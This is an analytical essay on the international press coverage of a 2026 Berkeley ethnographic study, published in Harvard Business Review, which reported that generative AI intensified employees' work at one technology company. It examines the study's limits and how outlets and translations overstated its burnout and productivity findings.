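# How the world's media reported the Berkeley study finding that generative AI intensifies work

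## What the Berkeley researchers did and what they published

On 9 February 2026, the management magazine *Harvard Business Review* published *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. They described an eight-month study of a US technology company of about 200 people, and reported that generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) had left the staff with more to do. Within weeks, news outlets in many countries had retold the story, most as a warning about burnout and some as good news about productivity.

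The two researchers described work intensification, meaning more effort packed into working life through a faster pace, a wider range of tasks, fewer pauses or longer hours. Ranganathan is an associate professor at Haas, and Ye is a doctoral student there. They wrote the article for managers, and it is short, with no methods appendix, tables or statistics about the workers. The American Association for Physician Leadership, a professional body for doctors in management, reprinted it under the same title. Ye explained more of the fieldwork in an interview with Laura Counts for Haas.

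### The fieldwork

The study ran from April to December 2025 at a company the article doesn't name. The researchers spent two days a week on site watching people work. Ranganathan and Ye also followed the company's internal communication channels and drew on more than 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools and let employees decide whether to use them. Much of the argument depends on that choice, because Ranganathan and Ye claim that people took on extra work voluntarily. They say AI made doing more feel possible and often rewarding in itself.

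In this kind of research, called ethnography, an observer spends long periods among people, watching and interviewing them, usually without measuring a fixed outcome. Ye told Counts that she followed how people structured their days and moved between tasks, and which tools they used for which work. She sat in on meetings and joined everyday conversations to hear how colleagues talked about AI, and whether they argued over it or had come to treat it as normal. In interviews, she asked people to walk her through their workflows and explain what had changed since AI arrived. She wanted to know what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, where their time went and how they felt at the end of the day.

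Ye said in the same interview that the project began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work or adds to it. As she watched and talked to people, she noticed a pattern around effort that did not fit the usual story about AI saving time, and the two researchers thought it was worth theorizing about. This counts somewhat in the study's favour, since an observer who had set out to document overwork might have seen little else. But the researchers noticed the pattern and described it using the same observations, so they have built a theory and not yet tested it. A test would need fresh evidence, ideally from another firm.

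### Three forms of intensification

Ranganathan and Ye use "task expansion" to describe workers taking on jobs that used to belong to others or that nobody would have done. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People across the company tried work they would previously have outsourced, put off or avoided. Ranganathan and Ye attribute this to AI filling gaps in workers' knowledge and giving them instant feedback and correction, which makes them less dependent on colleagues. Workers called it "just trying things", but together these experiments widened their jobs. Ranganathan and Ye concluded that staff absorbed work that might once have justified extra help or a new hire.

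One result was that engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting work that colleagues had made with AI. Some of those colleagues were "vibe-coding", which means describing to an AI what a program should do and letting it write the code. Engineers coached them and finished their half-complete pull requests (the proposed changes that programmers submit for review before anyone merges them into shared code). They gave much of this help over Slack, a workplace chat service, or in quick conversations at someone's desk. This observation probably best justifies the researchers' method, because a survey of only the designers might well have recorded time saved and missed the extra work for engineers.

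The researchers next describe blurred boundaries between work and non-work. AI removed much of the difficulty of starting from a blank page, so workers slipped small pieces of work into what had been breaks. They typed prompts at lunch, in meetings and while waiting for a file to load. Some described sending a “quick last prompt” before leaving their desks so that the tool could carry on without them. Because prompting felt like chatting, it rarely registered as work, and it spread into evenings and early mornings without much deliberate intention. Some workers said, often only in hindsight, that their breaks no longer refreshed them. The researchers write that the boundary was still there but had become easier to cross.

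Workers also multitasked more. An engineer might write code by hand while an AI generated another version, or run several agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) at once. People revived long-postponed jobs because the AI could handle them in the background. They spoke of having a "partner" and felt they were making progress. But they also constantly switched attention, often checked the AI's output and accumulated unfinished tasks. Expectations about speed rose too, which Ranganathan and Ye attributed more to what people saw their colleagues doing every day than to explicit demands from managers.

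These findings rest on two sorts of evidence, and the article does not always separate them. An observer in the office or chat channels could see a designer writing code, a prompt typed over lunch or an engineer helping a colleague, but only the workers could report that their breaks no longer restored them or that they felt under more pressure than before they used AI. The authors mark some of these reports with verbs such as “described” and “noted”. They give no counts, writing only that “many” workers felt more pressure, “some” found that downtime no longer restored them and “several” felt no less busy. A reader cannot tell whether “many” means ten of the people interviewed or thirty-five.

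### The cycle and the proposed remedy

Ranganathan and Ye link the three forms in what they call a self-reinforcing cycle. AI speeds up certain tasks, which raises expectations for speed. Workers rely more on AI to keep up, and this leads them to attempt a wider range of tasks, which increases both the amount of work and its density. The authors don't spell out how the cycle restarts, but presumably the extra work gives people another reason to turn to AI.

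Ye gave Counts a shorter version that centers on expectations. In it, greater capability leads to greater output, greater output leads people to expect more, and people expand their work again to meet the new expectation, until what used to be extra effort is the standard. Both versions are explanations the researchers built from what they saw and heard. They did not measure any of the links, which would be hard to do from field notes.

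The best-known quotation in the article comes from an engineer who had thought that being more productive with AI would save time and allow for less work. “You don’t work less,” the engineer told the researchers. “You just work the same amount or even more.” Ranganathan and Ye use this to sum up how several participants felt, which was more productive but no less busy, and in some cases busier than before. The engineer allows that the amount of work may stay the same, which would disappoint anyone who was promised free time but is not an increase.

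Their remedy is an “AI practice”, a set of workplace norms about when and how to use AI and when to stop. They reject the idea of leaving it to employees to regulate themselves, and put most of the responsibility on companies. They suggest these elements:

- **Pauses.** Short, protected breaks in which people check their assumptions before going further. Before a team settles a major decision, for example, someone would have to produce one counterargument and one explicit link to the organization's goals.
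- **Sequencing.** Rules about when work moves forward. Teams would batch notifications that are not urgent, hold updates until a natural break and protect periods of concentration, so that nobody has to react to each AI output as it appears.
- **Human grounding.** Time for check-ins and conversation with colleagues. The authors argue that AI hands a person a single, synthesized perspective, while creative work needs contact with several human ones.

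These norms are sensible enough, but Ranganathan and Ye do not report testing their effect on workloads at the company or anywhere else. They write with some confidence that the pauses would not slow work overall. That may be right, but the eight months of fieldwork, as they describe it, provides no evidence either way.

### Where the wording wavers

Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and most of the later coverage focused on it. The article mentions burnout several times, with different degrees of certainty. Near the start, Ranganathan and Ye write that workload creep, the gradual and often unnoticed growth of what a worker takes on, “can in turn lead to cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making”. In the same passage, they write that the early surge in productivity “can” give way to lower quality and to people leaving. They are warning about what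 might happen after the excitement fades, not describing what had happened at the company by December.

Further down, the authors write that overwork “can” impair judgement and make errors more likely. In the next sentence they drop the “can” and write that, for workers, “the cumulative effect is fatigue, burnout” and a growing sense that work is hard to step away from. That sentence reads as a finding on its own, but after the opening it looks more like the same warning in a firmer tone. The article contains no case or count of burned-out employees that would settle which reading is right. A little later the authors return to more cautious wording, “implications for burnout”.

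The magazine's summary line, which went out with the article in its news feed, omits the hedging. It does not mention burnout, but it attributes to the study a finding that AI tools “made productivity surge—as well as cognitive fatigue, unsustainable hours, and other problems”. Ranganathan and Ye wrote only that the changes “can be” unsustainable.

The same line also gives productivity more weight than the article does. The researchers mention a surge at the beginning but report no measure of it. They report that people felt more productive, and they caution that apparent gains can hide growing strain. A journalist in a hurry could therefore have taken either the surge or the harm from one sentence of the magazine's summary and presented it as an established result without inventing anything.

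Ye was more careful when she spoke to Counts, and did not use the word burnout. She said she was most surprised that people talked about momentum and new ability while they were prompting and experimenting, but that a different tone "sometimes" emerged when they stepped back, and they described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. This is a milder claim than burnout and fits the evidence in the article better. It also helps explain how a company could miss the problem, since an employee asked in the middle of a good session would have said things were going well.

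A smaller inconsistency concerns scope. The authors write in the past tense about one company, where AI tools “consistently intensified” work, but the title and the introductory paragraph above the reprinted article use the present tense and refer to AI in general. Someone who read only those lines would have concluded that the finding applied everywhere.

### What the design cannot show

The study did not track the workload of a similar team or firm without AI over the same months for comparison. If the company had been growing quickly in 2025, had cut staff, or had been working towards a big product launch, its employees might have felt busier with or without AI. The researchers do not report whether any of this happened. The comparison with earlier working life also seems to depend largely on memory, since Ye asked people in interviews to reflect on what had changed after AI came in.

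The gap weakens some claims more than others. It is hard to think of another reason why designers would start writing code with AI, or why engineers would then have that code to fix, and the workers themselves linked these changes to AI. So the study gives fairly good evidence of how AI can add to work. But its title is about whether AI added more work than it took away. Answering that would take a total, such as hours worked, tasks finished, or time saved on old tasks set against time spent on new ones. Ranganathan and Ye published no such figures, and no burnout rate.

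The researchers wrote that employees extended work into more hours of the day. This describes how work spreads across the day rather than how much of it there is, which is what "longer hours" would mean. Someone who sends one prompt at seven in the morning and another at nine at night has extended work in this way, but may have added only a few minutes to the working day. This can still do harm if those minutes interrupt time that used to be for rest.

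All of the evidence comes from one firm, in a business where a product manager can plausibly try an engineer's job with a chatbot's help. It is much less obvious what task expansion would look like in a hospital ward or a warehouse. The staff also chose whether to use the tools, so the keenest users may have been people inclined to take on more anyway. The company had about 200 employees, and the researchers conducted a little over 40 interviews, which covers about a fifth of the staff if each was with a different person. The article does not explain how the researchers picked the interviewees.

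None of this is unusual for ethnography, which can show how something happens but is poor at establishing how often or how much. The researchers also labelled the work in-progress research, which was fair because the fieldwork had ended in December and the article came out about six to ten weeks later. A full research paper would normally say how the researchers selected interviewees, how they sorted their notes and how many participants reported each experience. Searches of the web, preprints and news up to early December 2026 found no working paper or journal version of the study, though they may have missed one. The magazine article and the Haas interview remain the fullest accounts found, and neither includes the missing numbers.

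### Framing

Two outlets can report the article without a factual mistake and still leave readers with opposite impressions, depending on which part of a finding they put first and what they tell readers it means. The full headline of ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* presents higher burnout as something teams are facing now. The line beneath the headline of heise online's *Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense* opens with a significant rise in productivity before mentioning a warning.

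News stories can reasonably lead with burnout, since the researchers' article gives some grounds for that emphasis, but printing a burnout rate for the company would be an error because the researchers never published one. The news stories discussed below are a selection found through searches, not a count of all coverage. They can show which framings journalists used and how the wording changed from one outlet to another, but not what share of the world's press preferred each framing.

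## The first days in the American and British press

The first responses appeared on Monday 9 February 2026, the day *Harvard Business Review* published the article, and several American business and technology outlets had covered it by the end of Tuesday. Most of their writers worked from the magazine's text and did not speak to Ranganathan or Ye. The stories still differ a good deal because each writer led with a different part of the article and added different outside material.

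### What each outlet put first

TechCrunch, a technology and start-up news site, led with burnout among the people who had taken to AI most eagerly, and used the phrase “burnout machines”. This emphasis fits the study fairly closely, since staff chose whether to use the tools. It fits the engineers less well, because they had more to review as a result of their colleagues' enthusiasm for AI, whatever they thought of it themselves.

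Early on Tuesday afternoon, New York time, the business magazine *Fortune* presented the study as evidence of a broken promise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed to*, opened by saying that AI makes workers more productive but “could also be burning them out”. He then wrote that the “skyrocketing productivity AI promised is already taking hold in corporate America”, including at the company the researchers studied. This is hard to reconcile with his headline unless the effect AI was supposed to have was less work, rather than higher productivity. The study also covered only one firm, so it doesn't support his claim about corporate America.

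On the same day, Small (2026) made much the same contrast in *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not Less*, a three-paragraph piece for *Entrepreneur*, a magazine for business owners. He begins by saying that AI was supposed to lighten the load but is “actually making you work more”, which generalizes a finding about one company to everyone. He does not name the researchers or *Harvard Business Review*, or mention that the research was still in progress. He describes task expansion and the blurring of work and rest, but leaves out multitasking.

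Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, also covered the study on Tuesday and presented the finding as the latest example of an old pattern, in which people do more of anything that a machine makes easier. The article jokingly calls workers “go-getter rockstar ninjas” and compares the way they run AI tasks side by side to a short-order cook handling tickets. Its summary of the study is accurate, though, and covers product managers writing code, engineers reviewing it and breaks shrinking.

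FlowingData, a site about data and charts, had the most cautious wording of the day. The title of its post, *Less focused work with AI* (2026), refers to divided attention and doesn't mention burnout. The post introduces the finding with “So far it seems”, which suits research in progress, and describes AI as mostly creating a different kind of work and more of it. Most of the news stories mentioned only the added work, though a designer who starts writing code is also doing a slightly different job.

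Two American technology sites took the side of ordinary staff. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* starts from a general rule that “the ratchet of productivity only turns one way”, meaning that new work soon replaces any relief a machine brings. Its writer thinks a founder who plans to become a billionaire would probably love the sound of the company, but a hospital receptionist or school administrator would be much less pleased to hear about postponed hiring, doing other people's jobs and working during breaks.

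In Futurism's *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*, Landymore asked whether AI would make workers' lives easier and answered that it was “not looking good for the rank and file”. The study gives this reading some support, since an employer saves a salary when staff absorb work that might have justified a new hire. But Ranganathan and Ye did not compare ordinary staff with their managers, and they reported that many who took on more work found it rewarding. “Rank and file” is also not quite the right term for product managers and designers at a software company.

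The British trade site ITPro writes for people who run technology departments, and its reporter, Nicole Kobie, treated the finding as a management problem. She reports that staff found it empowering to take on a wider range of tasks, and that companies benefited because they had less need to hire or bring in outside help, before turning to the engineers who had to check the results. She also describes task expansion, blurred boundaries and multitasking as challenges caused by intensification, whereas Ranganathan and Ye describe them as the forms it takes. A manager who followed Kobie's account might look for a separate cause, such as a badly chosen tool, and miss the everyday behaviour that the researchers were describing.

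### Burnout and the gains from productivity

The outlets differed in how firmly they asserted burnout, and two of them were more certain in some parts of a story than in others.

| Report | Wording on burnout | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI “could also be burning them out” | Possible now |
| Small | Subheading: “risks burnout”. Text: burnout “offset any productivity gains” | A risk, then an actual cost |
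| Tech Brew | The early surge “can result in sloppier work and even burnout” | Possible later |
| Landymore | Workload creep can create a cycle “that leads to fatigue, burnout” | Possible later |
| ITPro | Headline: “higher levels of burnout”. Text: “workers risk burnout” | An actual increase, then a risk |
| Gizmodo | Does not use the word | None |

Kobie's text is more careful than its headline, perhaps because an editor wrote the headline, as happens in many newsrooms. Small's piece has a fairly careful subheading, but its text drops the caution. Harsh language and factual overstatement were fairly separate in this coverage. Gizmodo has the harshest headline of the group and calls the company's working life "hell on earth", but its writer never claims that anyone there burned out.

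Small's sentence about productivity goes furthest beyond the source. After telling readers that the result has “disastrous implications”, he writes, “Cognitive fatigue and burnout offset any productivity gains.” Supporting that claim would require measuring both the gains and the damage and finding the damage at least as large. Ranganathan and Ye measured neither and did not make the claim in their article. They warned only that the early gains might not last.

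Other parts of the original also contradict him. The researchers worry that overwork will make it harder for organizations “to distinguish genuine productivity gains from unsustainable intensity”. If fatigue and burnout had cancelled every gain, there would be no genuine gains to distinguish. Ye made a similar point when Counts asked her why an employer should worry about staff who volunteer for more work. She said she could see why some organizations might count it as a win, but that what looks like a boost in the short run can become harder to sustain. She added that the proposed norms were meant to keep productivity gains sustainable, not to slow innovation.

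Small ends by saying that companies need these norms to stop "short-term wins" from turning into overwork, so he too seems to think there are wins to protect. He probably wrote the sentence that way because he was condensing the passage. Kobie, summarizing the same passage, wrote that burnout and the other problems risk "eating away at productivity gains". Small leaves out that this is only a risk and adds "any". His claim could still prove true of this company or another, but finding out would take records of output, errors and resignations for longer than eight months.

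### Steam engines, looms and self-checkouts

Tech Brew made the most ambitious attempt to explain the finding. Its writer pointed out that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption, that textile workers worked harder after the power loom arrived, and that supermarket staff ended up supervising self-checkout machines on top of their other duties. These examples involve different mechanisms, and some resemble the company in the Berkeley study more closely than others.

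The coal example is well known in economics as the Jevons paradox. A better engine needs less coal for each job, so steam power becomes cheap enough for new jobs, and total coal consumption rises. Task expansion works in much the same way, with code in place of steam power. But the paradox is about total consumption, which coal merchants could measure, and Ranganathan and Ye have no equivalent measure of total work.

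The comparison with the loom fits less well. In Tech Brew's account, textile workers laboured harder because factories could now demand much higher quotas. At the company in the study, colleagues' example raised expectations more than managers' demands did. Managers could later set a quota once they had got used to the higher output, but the researchers did not report that this had happened.

The self-checkout is the most ordinary of the comparisons and probably the best. Customers now do a version of the cashier's old job and make mistakes, so the cashier has the new task of watching over a row of unreliable machines. The engineers who repaired their colleagues' AI-written code were in much the same position.

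In all three examples, machines created work. Working hours in industrial countries fell a long way in the 150 years after the power loom spread, so the pattern does not always hold, but Tech Brew does not mention this. The newsletter's writer also doubts the remedy and, under the heading “The hamster wheel never stops”, tells readers not to expect companies to slow down a productivity gold rush voluntarily.

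The newsletter Tech Brew cites two figures to show that the matter is already urgent: about 12% of US workers use AI at work every day, according to Gallup, and employers attributed more than 50,000 US job cuts to AI in 2025. It sensibly warns that many of those employers do not seem to have tools capable of replacing the people they dismissed, and argues that the remaining staff have to take on more. That may well be happening, but it is a different cause of overwork from the one Ranganathan and Ye observed. The people they studied had mostly sought out extra work themselves, whereas staff who take over the duties of dismissed colleagues have no choice.

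### Where the reporters got their material

In the stories by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Small, Tech Brew, Gizmodo, Landymore and Kobie, every quotation from Ranganathan, Ye or the company's staff comes from the magazine article. At least one business reporter asked the researchers for comment but got no immediate reply. Counts interviewed Ye, but she was writing for the researchers' own university and did not ask how many employees had reported each experience, or whether anything else at the company had changed in 2025.

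*Fortune* did the most reporting beyond the article. Quiroz-Gutierrez spoke to Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker who directs a program at Elevate Point in Brooklyn. She told him that pressure without time to recharge could make workers less productive, and that skipping breaks also means losing relationships with colleagues, which matter as much to working life as the work does. Her comments go beyond the magazine article, where the main concern about breaks is that they no longer restored people. But she was speaking generally as a clinician, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no evidence from her about the company or about AI in particular.

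His other interviewee was Josh Cardoz, the chief creative and learning officer at Sponge, who advises organizations on preparing their staff for AI. Cardoz wants leaders to define what fluency with AI means for each role, consult employees when setting strategy, and check that quality isn't suffering. He also wants companies to encourage people to adopt the tools, calm their fears, and elevate those who already get the most out of them. Encouraging more use is odd advice in a story about overwork, because the staff at the Berkeley company needed no encouragement, and the ones getting the most out of AI were presumably among those at greatest risk of doing too much. Cardoz seems to be answering the more common question of how to win over reluctant employees.

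Gizmodo's writer built a longer argument from an interview and a survey. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said in an interview the previous October that he could no longer come up with ideas fast enough. The writer treated this as the same intensification, experienced by somebody who enjoys it. In the survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in 2024, half of US workers were very or extremely satisfied with their jobs, as were 42% of those with lower incomes. Workers were most satisfied with their relationships with co-workers, at 64%, and much less satisfied with their opportunities to develop skills, at 37%. The writer concluded that having fewer colleagues and more new things to learn would not make most people happier.

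The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the second half is probably the opposite of what the survey suggests. If only 37% of people are very satisfied with their chances to develop skills, many of the others may want more, and they could welcome a tool that lets a designer learn some programming. Ranganathan and Ye found that people often enjoyed using AI this way, at least at first.

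Gizmodo's last outside source is an anonymous employee of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, who had written to the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*. The employee said colleagues had to handle a larger workload by working harder, and sometimes longer, for no more money, and doubted that generative AI had been productive once the proofreading and “general babysitting” were included. Gizmodo uses the letter to suggest that the sense of productivity at the company in the Berkeley study might be an illusion, a fair doubt that few other journalists raised. The letter is weaker as evidence of what the study found, because the CrowdStrike employee described pressure from above, which is nearly the opposite of taking on extra work voluntarily, as the study's workers did.

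Gizmodo's writer also embellishes in places, writing that workers “furtively” fed tasks to their AI tools in meetings, though nothing in the researchers' account suggests that anyone was hiding it.

Other writers looked for support in other studies. Landymore placed the Berkeley work in a "growing body of evidence" against the AI industry's promises, alongside research on disappointing revenue and on shoddy AI-made work that colleagues have to fix. Kobie cited Atlassian, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Berkeley study closely matches the research on shoddy work, because its engineers complained about having to fix such work, but it only loosely matches the research on revenue, since the Berkeley researchers described people who got more done and had trouble stopping. For a worker's view, TechCrunch quoted a commenter from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

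Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Small mentions the engineers' extra reviewing. This is a serious omission because it is the study's clearest example of one person's enthusiasm adding to someone else's workload. Without it, overwork looks like a matter of self-control. Landymore, Kobie, Tech Brew and Gizmodo all included it in some form.

Coverage of the proposed remedy was also uneven. Gizmodo left it out. Kobie reported in ITPro that companies should build in "intentional pauses" to give staff a break, but Ranganathan and Ye meant the pauses for checking assumptions. Landymore called the researchers optimistic for thinking that guidelines would help. None of the six writers pointed out that the researchers had reported no test of the remedy.

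The same six reports said little about the limits of the evidence. Most called the research ongoing or in progress, and Gizmodo aptly called it a “case study”, but none mentioned that it had no comparison group. Small wrote that the researchers “tracked 200 employees”, and Kobie wrote that they followed the habits of 200 workers, but 200 was the approximate size of the whole company. Readers could easily mistake the number for the sample size of a survey.

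### Programmers compare the study with their own work

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, linked to the article on the day it appeared and wrote that it captured an effect he had noticed in himself. AI made him more productive, he wrote, but he often had two or three projects running in parallel, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day felt almost gone. He had also talked to people who were losing sleep because they could not resist adding another feature with “just one more prompt”. He thought AI had disrupted decades of intuition about sustainable ways of working, and that finding a new balance would take time and discipline.

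Willison's experience supports the part of the study about multitasking, which he quoted at length. FlowingData picked out the same passage a day later. His experience less clearly supports the claim that people work more. Someone who is worn out after two hours may work very intensely for a morning and then stop, if nobody expects them to carry on.

A reader submitted Willison's post to Hacker News, where users had given it 140 points after six hours. The discussion grew to at least 278 comments. Some readers complained that the link should have gone to the magazine article, which already had its own thread on the site. Because this discussion started from Willison's post, most commenters talked about writing software with AI agents, and hardly anyone mentioned designers or product managers. The commenters chose to take part, usually under pseudonyms, so the thread doesn't show how common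 their views were among programmers.

Many of them recognized the pull that Willison described. One, who posts as fhd2, compared it to gambling, because the AI would get a feature about 80% right and the rest would seem one more round away for hours. fhd2 also gave perhaps the most informative account in the thread. They used AI agents on some projects and worked in the old way on most, and found that only the agents led them into long digressions and broke their concentration. They used to think about an idea for a while and usually drop it, but now they spent a few hours pursuing it and often dropped it anyway. This is one person's impression, but it compares work with and without AI over the same period, which the Berkeley study could not do.

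Another commenter, wiseowise, argued that managers did not need to push anybody because the fear of missing out was enough. Colleagues were spending whole weekends on AI projects, and once that became the baseline, anyone who did not join in would look slow. Ranganathan and Ye observed something very similar about expectations at a different workplace.

The sharpest disagreement was over who was to blame. A commenter called singularfutur wrote that management turns every gain in efficiency into higher quotas, and that workers should respond by organizing. Opponents replied that companies that gave in to organized labour would lose to newer ones that adopted the technology, or that the real pressure came from customers, who benefit from getting more for less. Someone else quoted the article's statement that the company had not required anyone to use AI. That counts against quotas as the explanation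 for this company, but it doesn't settle the wider argument, because an employer can leave the tools optional and still come to rely on the output. A later commenter wrote that workers are no better off if they can keep up Willison's pace for only an hour or two and their employer expects it for eight.

Some doubters did not believe in the productivity at all, and one told fhd2 that anyone who thought AI got 80% right by itself was a victim of the AI companies' propaganda. Others thought the strain came from using the tools badly, and that a programmer who wrote clear design documents would have much less supervising to do. Some people had simply benefited from the extra capacity. One had used it to automate household administration and a backlog of small personal projects, and described the result as satisfying and calming. Another reported spending a lot more time with family, and someone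 replied that such free time is rare because more work usually fills it.

A later commenter wrote about software for blind users of Android and Linux. In a month of building with AI, they had made a command-line program on their phone and a full desktop environment accessible enough to use, and could now do real work on the phone. They wrote that none of it would have happened without AI. In the researchers' terms this is task expansion, because nobody would otherwise have done the work, and for this user it was plainly worth doing.

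## Coverage in other countries and languages, February and March 2026

Reports from outside the United States and Britain began to appear on Tuesday 10 February, the day after *Harvard Business Review* published the article. Most of the writers worked from an existing English text. Some read the *Harvard Business Review* article, others retold reports from TechCrunch or another news site, and the Chinese edition of *Fortune* translated the American edition's story in full.

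Writers did not always name their source. TechCrunch's story included material that Ranganathan and Ye had not published, such as a Hacker News comment from someone whose team's expectations had “tripled”. If a foreign report repeats this comment alongside an economics study that found time savings of only 3%, it almost certainly draws on TechCrunch's story, directly or indirectly.

Most readers abroad had no other account of the research, so they relied on this coverage for the study's caveats. These were that the research was still in progress, that it covered a single company of about 200 people, and that the staff took on extra work mostly without being asked.

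### Journalists who read the magazine article

The German technology site heise online gave the most careful account. Its writer described the results as interim and the study as unfinished, and reported when the fieldwork took place, roughly how large the company was, and that nobody there had to use AI. The writer opened by saying that people worked faster and sometimes longer, “possibly at the expense of their health”, which is about as much as the study supports.

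Later in the piece, the writer is less cautious, saying that once the early enthusiasm fades, employees feel overwhelmed and the health consequences “include chronic fatigue and burnout”. Ranganathan and Ye did not report a chronic condition in anyone. But their own wording on burnout varies, so someone who read their article closely could easily have come away with both the cautious version and the stronger one.

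The heise story ends, “It takes time and discipline to find a new balance.” Simon Willison had written something very close to this on his blog on 9 February. The story does not mention him, and a German reader would naturally take the sentence for the researchers' advice. If the writer did borrow it, then even the most careful of these reports mixed the study with the early reaction to it. Heise translated the English page from German with software and then edited it. This may explain some of its stranger phrases, such as the advice that companies should expand their “business scope” deliberately, when the researchers were concerned with the scope of people's jobs.

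ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site with Russian and English editions, published a longer summary, *Study Reveals AI Increases Employee Workload*, on 10 February. It covers the engineers' extra checking and mentoring, the optional use of AI, the proposed remedy and all three forms of intensification. It also keeps the "can" and "may" in the warnings about burnout and falling quality. But it doesn't mention that the research was still in progress, and it credits the study to *Harvard Business Review* and its "experts" without naming Berkeley or either author.

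The English version of the summary appears to have been translated back from Russian. The “quick last prompt” that workers sent before leaving their desks has become a “quick command”, and the working day is now “less natural”, probably a remnant of a phrase about natural breaks. The writer ends by recalling a Nobel laureate's prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment. That prediction is compatible with the finding that people had more to do, because a company whose staff absorb the work of a possible new hire has busier employees and one fewer job to offer.

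OMR, a German digital-marketing company, was much less careful than heise with the same evidence. *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) describes a "measurable intensification of work" and, under the headline, a "high-speed trap". Ranganathan and Ye published no measurement of workload, so "measurable" misleads readers about the kind of study it was. OMR's page is dated 1 January 2026, more than five weeks before Ranganathan and Ye's article came out, so its real date is unclear.

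Two Australian publications for people who manage or work with technology covered the study. The Australian Computer Society's Information Age opens with what AI helps employees do, then says the changes “may be unsustainable” and leave workers “risking burnout”. It reports that the staff took up the tools voluntarily and found them empowering. In *AI’s hidden catch*, published on the trade site iStart on 18 February, Wright (2026) warned company leaders that early surges in productivity might look attractive and hide a downside. Her framing is close to Kobie's in ITPro, a British publication whose readers do similar jobs.

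The Malaysian daily *The Star* ran its report, *AI promised to save time. Researchers find it’s doing the opposite* (2026), on the same day as Wright's. It calls the research “an ongoing study” near the top. But just before that, it says recent findings show the promise of a lighter workload to be “misleading”, and just after, it cites the study as part of the evidence that AI “isn't reducing workloads at all”. One unfinished study of one firm can't support so broad a conclusion, and the writer evidently took little notice of the caveat.

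### Retellings of TechCrunch

TechCrunch's *The first signs of burnout are coming from the people who embrace AI the most* spread furthest in this group. It described the work as "in-progress research" at a 200-person company and, in the copy on longform.social, warned that companies were "at risk of becoming burnout machines". Four sites, in Romania, South Korea, Ukraine and India, retold the story without saying that the research was in progress. TechCrunch put that label in an introductory clause, before mentioning the researchers and the company, which probably made it easy to cut.

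An undated article on the Romanian technology site ITMania follows TechCrunch almost paragraph by paragraph without crediting it. It puts the number of employees at the company at “aproximativ douăzeci” (about twenty) instead of 200. The mistake should have been possible to catch, because the article then mentions more than forty in-depth interviews, which would average more than two per employee. The error makes the company seem too small to generalize from and makes it seem that the researchers interviewed everyone there.

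The Romanian version is otherwise fairly faithful. It says that nobody at the company was under pressure or had new targets to meet, and it keeps TechCrunch's “at risk” by saying that firms run a risk of becoming factories of burnout. The writer also quotes the researchers' sentence about “fatigue, burnout” and the growing difficulty of stepping away from work. Ranganathan and Ye dropped their own “can” in that sentence, so an accurate translation gave Romanian readers the firmest claim in the original without the warnings around it.

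In South Korea, DigitalToday published a much shorter version of TechCrunch's story, which it credited. It said the study found that adopting AI “accelerates burnout rather than reducing workloads”, and a photo caption states as fact that adopting AI accelerates burnout. It quoted the engineer as saying, “AI lets me do more work, but it ultimately made me work longer.” The engineer had said that people work “the same amount or even more”. Translation into Korean and back into English could explain the different wording, but is unlikely to explain the new claim about longer hours.

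DigitalToday also quotes the researchers as warning that AI “is not supporting employees' work but is instead increasing fatigue and stress”. It is unclear where this quotation comes from, and it doesn't sound like them, since Counts recorded Ye talking about workers feeling that they could do more. The last paragraph of the Korean story also contradicts the quotation by saying that AI strengthens what employees can do.

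The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua had published its version by 10 February, also crediting TechCrunch. Its headline, *Employees burn out faster in companies that actively implement AI*, makes a comparison that the study could not support, because the researchers did not observe any company without AI or count cases of burnout. The article itself mentions only a risk of exhausted workers.

One sentence on the English page of dev.ua reverses the finding by saying that workers “didn’t feel like they were getting more done” as a result of what AI allowed them to do. Judging by the Romanian and Indian versions, TechCrunch must have meant that people did more because the tools made more feel possible, not because anyone had told them to. The “not” became attached to the wrong verb somewhere in the rewriting or translation. Readers of this page would conclude that the staff felt unproductive,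 but the study's puzzling finding is that they felt productive and were still no less busy.

The Mainstream's *Burnout emerges as a hidden cost of rapid AI adoption at work* (2026), from an Indian site for technology executives, also appeared on 10 February. It reproduces the engineer's remark accurately and says that no one had to work longer hours or meet higher targets. But it refers to *Harvard Business Review* only as “a business journal” and doesn't mention TechCrunch. It also says that burnout “became evident” during the eight months of research, whereas the researchers only warned that it might follow the early excitement.

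All four sites kept the Hacker News comment. Its anonymous writer had said that since their team adopted AI for everything, expectations and stress had tripled while productivity had risen by “maybe 10%”, and that management was pressing everyone to prove the investment worthwhile. DigitalToday and dev.ua both dropped the “maybe”, which made an offhand guess look like a firm figure. A more serious problem is that the comment describes pressure from management, and workers at the company in the Berkeley study had described very little of that. ITMania still introduces the comment as “the same experience”. Readers in Bucharest or Kyiv would have had trouble telling that the engineer and the commenter were describing quite different causes of overwork.

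### The Chinese translation of Fortune's story

Fortune China (财富中文网) published a full translation on 28 February, 18 days after the English original, with the translator credited and the English text underneath. The headline, *研究人员警告:在劳动力市场中,AI正产生与预期相反的效果*, translates roughly as "Researchers warn that AI is having the opposite of its expected effect in the labour market". Quiroz-Gutierrez had written "workforce", whereas "labour market" suggests hiring and wages, which neither his story nor the study was about.

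The translation kept nearly everything, including the 200 employees and the details that the research was still under way and that nobody had forced them to use AI. *Fortune* had claimed that the promised surge in productivity was “already taking hold in corporate America”, while the Chinese wording is only that it has begun to show. Both claims are too broad for a study of one firm, but the Chinese one is less of an exaggeration.

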